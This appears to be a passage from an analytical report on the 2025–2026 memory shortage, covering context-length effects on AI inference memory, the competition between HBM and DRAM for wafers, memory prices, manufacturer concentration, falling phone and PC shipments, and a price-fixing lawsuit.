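The growth rate of demand is the weakest part of the calculation. It is based on tokens from all models, and a token from a small model takes far less work than one from Kimi K2.6. If much of the growth came from small models, such as those that summarize search results, demand for the large ones would be rising more slowly. The upper estimate also assumes that engineers use their whole allowance. Epoch AI describes its figures as highly uncertain. It expects a shortage to raise the price of the largest models first, while everyday users move to smaller ones. Anthropic had already reduced its customers' quotas at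 peak hours.

### Whether longer contexts absorb the savings

Epoch AI estimates that supply falls 40-fold when the prompt grows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. At 3.4-fold growth a year, new chips would take three years to make up for this. The estimate overstates the drop for agents because it treats every prompt as new. As SemiAnalysis explains, the cached share of the input approaches 100% as a conversation goes on. Caching saves the arithmetic of prefill but requires keeping the whole conversation in memory, so it shifts the load from processing to memory, which is scarcer.

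Kimi K2.6's cache takes up about a ninth as much memory per token as Llama 3 70B's, thanks to compression and numbers stored in fewer bits. But a request of 262,000 tokens is 32 times as long as one of 8,192, so its cache takes up 9.2 GB on Kimi K2.6, compared with 2.7 GB for the shorter request on Llama 3 70B.

How quickly typical contexts are growing is less clear. Epoch AI cites an average of about 6,000 input tokens across general use. The coding tasks in the benchmark NVIDIA used average about 27,000, and the median request in SemiAnalysis' recorded sessions has 142,000. These figures come from different groups of users and do not form a trend, but they suggest that moving work from chatbots to coding agents would multiply demand for memory even if users of either did not change their habits.

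The Inference Performance Index keeps the context fixed at 262,000 tokens, so its 4.6-fold growth doesn't account for longer contexts. If the average context of agents had doubled in the same year, and memory for caches were the limit, the number of agents that the world's chips could serve would have grown only 2.3-fold, more slowly than the chips' arithmetic capacity. Average contexts could still grow, because leading models already accept up to a million tokens.

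## The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

Longer contexts increase AI companies' demand for memory, and since 2025 manufacturers have been unable to make enough. The shortage is a limit on how many bytes the industry can produce in a year, so it affects phones and PCs as well as AI chips. The memory wall is a separate limit on how fast one chip can read its data, and it would remain even if memory were free.

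### From packaging to HBM to ordinary DRAM

The first bottleneck in AI chip production came in late 2024 and early 2025, when TSMC could not package enough chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). As TSMC expanded its packaging capacity, the shortage moved to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's HBM by value in 2025, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor silicon.

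Hardly anyone outside AI uses HBM, so a share of 90% is weak evidence of scarcity. The lack of other buyers does explain why the four companies could not easily get more. A designer that needs processor silicon can outbid phone makers for it, but one that needs HBM has to take it from another AI chip designer or wait for new capacity. Part of the rise came from American export controls, which closed the Chinese market. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) gives better evidence of scarcity. By 17 December 2025, the company had already agreed prices and volumes for all the HBM it would make in 2026.

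Memory also took a growing share of what designers spend on parts. Epoch AI estimates that HBM made up 52% of spending on AI chip components in the first quarter of 2024 and 63% in the last quarter of 2025, while processor silicon stayed at 13% to 14%. By the end of 2025, designers were spending nearly five times as much on HBM as on processor silicon. Counting only the uncertainty in HBM costs, the ranges for HBM's share are 48% to 56% and 60% to 67%. They would overlap only if the errors in all the other parts ran in the opposite direction, so the rise is probably real. Much of the rise came from designers choosing more memory per chip, as Nvidia did with Blackwell Ultra. Total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

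Ordinary DRAM became scarce in the autumn of 2025. Cloud companies had begun ordering it in large amounts for general-purpose servers, and manufacturers had little stock left. The market research firm TrendForce estimates contract prices, which large buyers negotiate with the manufacturers. Evertiq reported its forecasts in *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025), *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026) and *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026). The table shows how far the forecasts fell behind prices.

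| Quarter | First forecast of the rise in one quarter | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 8–13%, raised to 18–23% in October | 45–50% |
| Q1 2026 | 55–60% in January | 90–95% in February |

Many buyers paid less than these figures suggest, some because they had negotiated earlier. In the last quarter of 2025, the average price Samsung received rose by about 40% and Micron's by about 17%. The industry's DRAM revenue is a safer guide to average prices. It was $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* puts it at $192.6 billion a year later. If the industry shipped about 20% more bits, as Micron expected for 2026, the average price per bit nearly quadrupled in a year.

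In September 2026 Nikhil Cherian of Google Cloud said that high-performance memory made up more than 75% of the hardware cost of an AI server, according to TrendForce's *Google Says Memory Tops 75% of Server BOM* (2026). Epoch AI's 63% figure covers only the parts of the chip and predates most of the price increases. Cherian was also presenting Google's chips and software as a remedy.

### Three manufacturers and slow factories

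Samsung had 37.8% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix 28.7% and Micron 20.6%. The same three companies make the HBM. A new competitor would have to spend $15 billion to $20 billion on a single factory before it had any customers, according to SlashGear's *Two Companies Make Most Of The Memory Chips Inside Of Our Devices* (2026). Smaller Taiwanese manufacturers using older production processes have gained from the shortage, but the three large companies still take 87% of the revenue.

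HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same production capacity. Micron gives the "trade ratio" as three to one, meaning that a gigabyte of HBM uses about as much silicon wafer as three gigabytes of DDR5. S&P Global (2026) reports that by June 2026 a Micron executive put the ratio at more than three and rising with each generation. The lower density of HBM chips explains a factor of nearly two, and chips lost to faulty stacks probably explain part of the rest. At three to one, the 288 GB of HBM in one Blackwell Ultra chip takes up capacity that could have produced about 860 GB of ordinary memory, enough for 72 phones with 12 GB each.

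The investment bank William Blair estimates that SK Hynix now puts more than half of its DRAM wafers into HBM. A manufacturer that moves half its wafers to HBM halves its output of ordinary memory and cuts its total output of bits by a third. Profit motivated the shift. William Blair puts the gross margin on HBM at 55% to 65%, compared with 25% to 45% for DRAM in the past.

That incentive has since weakened. In October 2025, TrendForce expected DDR5 to become more profitable than HBM3E early in 2026, and thought manufacturers might then move capacity back to DDR5. Micron's gross margin across all its products reached 87% in the summer of 2026, well above William Blair's estimate for HBM, so ordinary memory is probably now more profitable. AI companies then have to pay more for HBM to keep manufacturers from moving wafers to ordinary memory, so a shortage of one kind of memory spreads to the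 other.

A simple calculation shows how much room there is for both. Let total capacity be 100 this year, measured by the ordinary memory it could produce, and let it grow 20% a year. Suppose that HBM uses 20 of the 100 and grows by a factor m each year. The capacity left for everything else after t years is

R = 100 × 1.2^t − 20 × m^t

| Years | Total capacity | Left for other memory if HBM grows 1.4-fold a year | Left if HBM doubles every year |
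|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 120 | 92 | 80 |
| 2 | 144 | 105 | 64 |
| 3 | 173 | 118 | 13 |

Micron expects the HBM market to grow about 40% a year in dollars, from $35 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2028. If output grew at that rate, other products would still get more memory each year over that period. If it doubled every year, phones and PCs would get the same amount of memory in the first year and almost none by the third. This assumes that HBM starts with 20% of memory output, but a different share would change when phones and PCs run out by a year or two at most, because HBM output would be growing so much faster than the total. Either HBM output has to grow much more slowly than the amount of AI computing power sold, which grows 2.5-fold a year, or manufacturers have to expand total memory output much faster than 20% a year.

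Expansion depends on clean rooms, the dust-free halls where manufacturers process wafers, and Micron reported that these were taking longer to build everywhere. It expected its first new factory in Idaho to produce wafers in mid-2027 and its second to be operating by the end of 2028. Its planned factory in New York would add supply only from 2030. A plant in Singapore should add capacity for packaging HBM in 2027, but it will not add wafers.

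Memory makers have increased their investment as prices have risen. In December 2025 Micron planned to invest $20 billion in its 2026 financial year, up from an earlier plan of $18 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Micron’s Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026) reported in March that the figure would exceed $25 billion, and the final figure was $27.4 billion. For the following year Micron expects to invest about $25 billion in the first half and more in the second, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours*. Most of the latest increase is for construction, mainly to have clean rooms ready sooner in late 2028 and beyond. Epoch AI writes that customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the lithography machines in them.

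### The effect on phones and PCs

Cloud companies were willing to accept higher prices to secure their supply, and makers of cheap phones could not match those prices. According to a forecast that the market research firm IDC published on 2 December 2026, supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of the available capacity for DRAM and flash memory. Gangwar's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (2026) summarized the forecast the next day. The table also draws on another summary, Mediasat's *IDC* (2026). The 2025 figures for phone prices and PCs are calculated from IDC's percentage changes.

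| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped (millions) | 1,270 | 1,090 | 953 |
| Average phone price | $455 | $586 | $682 |
| PCs shipped (millions) | 296 | 255 | 227 |

Phone makers last shipped fewer than a billion phones in 2012, and PC makers last shipped so few computers in 2005. IDC still expects phone revenue to rise slightly in 2027, because the lost sales are of cheap phones. It forecasts that shipments of phones under $200 will fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. Memory is a larger part of the cost of a cheap phone, so IDC expects Android shipments to fall 15.8% in 2027 and iPhone shipments only 2.8%.

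Smartphone shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were already 22% lower than a year earlier, a record fall, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). Limited supply contributed to the fall, as did high prices. Cristiano Amon, chief executive of the phone-chip company Qualcomm, complained that "the issue is just availability", as quoted by Savov in *Smartphone market to shrink 13% due to memory chip crisis, says IDC*.

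IDC's forecasts of when the shortage will end have changed about as much as TrendForce's price forecasts. In February 2026, Popal and Jeronimo (2026) expected memory prices to stabilize by mid-2027 and phone shipments to grow 2% that year. By December, IDC expected shipments to fall 12.6% in 2027 and the shortage not to ease before the second half of 2028, at least a year later than it had forecast in February. Its forecast for 2026 shipments improved, however, from the 16.7% fall that Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026) predicted in August in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* to a 14% fall in December.

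### A lasting constraint or another cycle

The memory industry has gone through many booms and slumps. When prices are high, all the manufacturers decide to build at about the same time. The factories take years to build and then start producing together, often after demand has weakened, and the price collapses. DRAM prices rose for about two years to a peak in 2018, then fell by more than half within about a year. Micron's record quarterly free cash flow from that peak stood until late 2025. Another slump followed the pandemic. In November 2025, UDN's *DRAM 第4季漲價風暴將起 合約價估季增逾五成、CSP 帶頭喊買* reported TrendForce's view that the market had quickly turned from price cuts and stock clearance to a sellers' market.

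Several signs from late 2026 fit the start of another turn. According to ITHome's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%*, the quarterly increase in contract prices slowed from about 80% in the second quarter to about 40% in the third, with 20% expected in the fourth. For ordinary DRAM, TrendForce estimates a fourth-quarter increase of 10% to 15%. Phone and PC makers have reached the limit of what they can pay. UDN's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%* reports that PC makers are still buying actively because they expect a shortage in 2027. Such stockpiling raises orders above actual use, and orders drop sharply when buyers start using up their stocks.

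DRAM prices are still rising, however, and their rise has slowed partly because long-term agreements now cap prices on nearly half of purchases. Some of these agreements set a minimum price as well as a maximum, so they could also slow a decline and make the next slump milder than that of 2018.

Soon after its November 2025 forecast, IDC described a "potentially permanent, strategic reallocation of the world's silicon wafer capacity", as quoted in Thurrott's *IDC Says Global Memory Shortage Could Tank PC and Smartphone Sales*. The rising trade ratio supports this view, since each new generation of HBM takes more wafers for the same number of bytes. Micron wrote in December 2025 that supply would remain "substantially short of the demand for the foreseeable future". Micron profits when buyers believe this and sign long contracts, but it is also spending its own money on the same expectation.

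The slow progress of DRAM technology is a stronger argument. Ma and Patterson's figures imply that the capacity of a DRAM chip now grows by less than 15% a year, compared with 26% to 59% in the past. If chip capacity is a fair guide to bits per wafer, manufacturers used to get most of their growth from smaller cells and now need many more wafers and factories. This slowdown will outlast the current prices and makes each additional byte more expensive to supply, but manufacturers could still build too much capacity.

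The two readings differ mostly on how much memory AI companies will buy in 2028. IDC assumes that they and other server customers will get the new capacity first because they pay more. But the largest cloud companies' spending has been growing much faster than their cash flow, and if investors stopped covering the difference, demand would be weaker when the new factories open. If prices are still far above production costs once the factories planned for 2027 and 2028 are running at full output, the case for a lasting constraint will be much stronger.

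Seventeen plaintiffs offer another explanation in a class action they filed on 25 June 2026 in a federal court in California. Law360's *Major Chipmakers Sued For Price-Fixing Amid 'RAMpocalypse'* summarizes their allegation that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron made the shortage worse by fixing memory supply and prices. According to SlashGear, the plaintiffs argue that the companies coordinated their move to HBM to make ordinary memory scarce.

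Memory makers have pleaded guilty to fixing prices before. In an earlier American case, Samsung paid a fine of $300 million and Hynix $185 million, and some executives went to prison. Micron avoided prosecution by cooperating. But federal courts have since twice declined to infer an agreement from the companies' parallel production cuts (James, 2026, *Inside the history of DRAM price-fixing lawsuits*). The plaintiffs in the new suit rely on HBM to prove an agreement.

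While HBM earned higher margins, each company had its own reason to move to it, so the move is poor evidence of an agreement between them. The investment figures are ambiguous. Micron's capital spending rose from $4.5 billion in the autumn quarter of 2025 to $10.8 billion in the summer quarter of 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to keep memory scarce. But its revenue quadrupled in the same period, so the share it invested fell from a third to a fifth. Either long construction times or deliberate restraint could explain that fall.

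### What a high price proves

Micron's accounts show that memory prices now have little to do with production costs. In the autumn of 2025, the company had revenue of $13.6 billion and a gross margin of 56.8%, so its memory cost about $5.9 billion to make. In the summer of 2026, revenue was $54.2 billion and the margin was 87.0%, which implies costs of about $7.1 billion. Costs rose by 20% while revenue quadrupled, so almost all of the increase in revenue came from higher prices.

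A price that far above cost means that buyers want more memory than manufacturers can currently supply. Manufacturers may still be able to make more, and the high price gives them a strong reason to try. Another memory factory takes $20 billion and a few years to build, and chip makers are already spending money to relieve the shortage. The heat that stopped clock speeds from rising was a different kind of limit, because no amount of money would have made an ordinary transistor leak less than physics allows.

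The shortage slows the building of AI systems mainly by limiting how many chips designers can complete, and less by raising the price of HBM. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so components cost at most about a quarter of what customers pay. HBM makes up 63% of component costs, or at most about a sixth of the chip's price. If the price of HBM doubled and Nvidia passed on the whole increase, a chip would cost about 16% more. Few AI companies would cancel orders over that.

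Early in 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told CNBC that the shortage was "constraining a lot of the deployment" and, to a smaller extent, research, because testing new ideas takes many chips (quoted in Financial Express, *Supply chain issues ‘a choke point’ for AI development*). He did not expect memory to remain the limit. "Right now, it's memory chips, but it'll probably be something else tomorrow", he told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*.

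Sales of AI chips have kept growing so far. Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled in the year to October 2026, while phone and PC makers shipped less. AI companies probably would have installed even more chips if memory had been plentiful, but most of the shortage fell on customers they could outbid. The calculation of wafer capacity shows that this protection is temporary, because fast growth in HBM would use up what remains for phones and PCs within a few years. After that, AI companies could only take memory from one another.

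Designers are already adapting to the shortage. Liu's *What's CXL?* reports that Google and Nvidia are putting more effort into alternatives such as CXL, a standard for connecting extra memory to processors. ITHome reports that Nvidia is also considering cutting the HBM stacks of its planned Rubin Ultra chip from 12 layers to 8. Each chip would have a third less memory, so the same supply of DRAM could go into 50% more chips. This would raise the count of H100-equivalents by half without adding any memory to hold users' conversations. The memory would also cost 10% to 20% more per bit, because each stack needs a base chip regardless of its number of layers.
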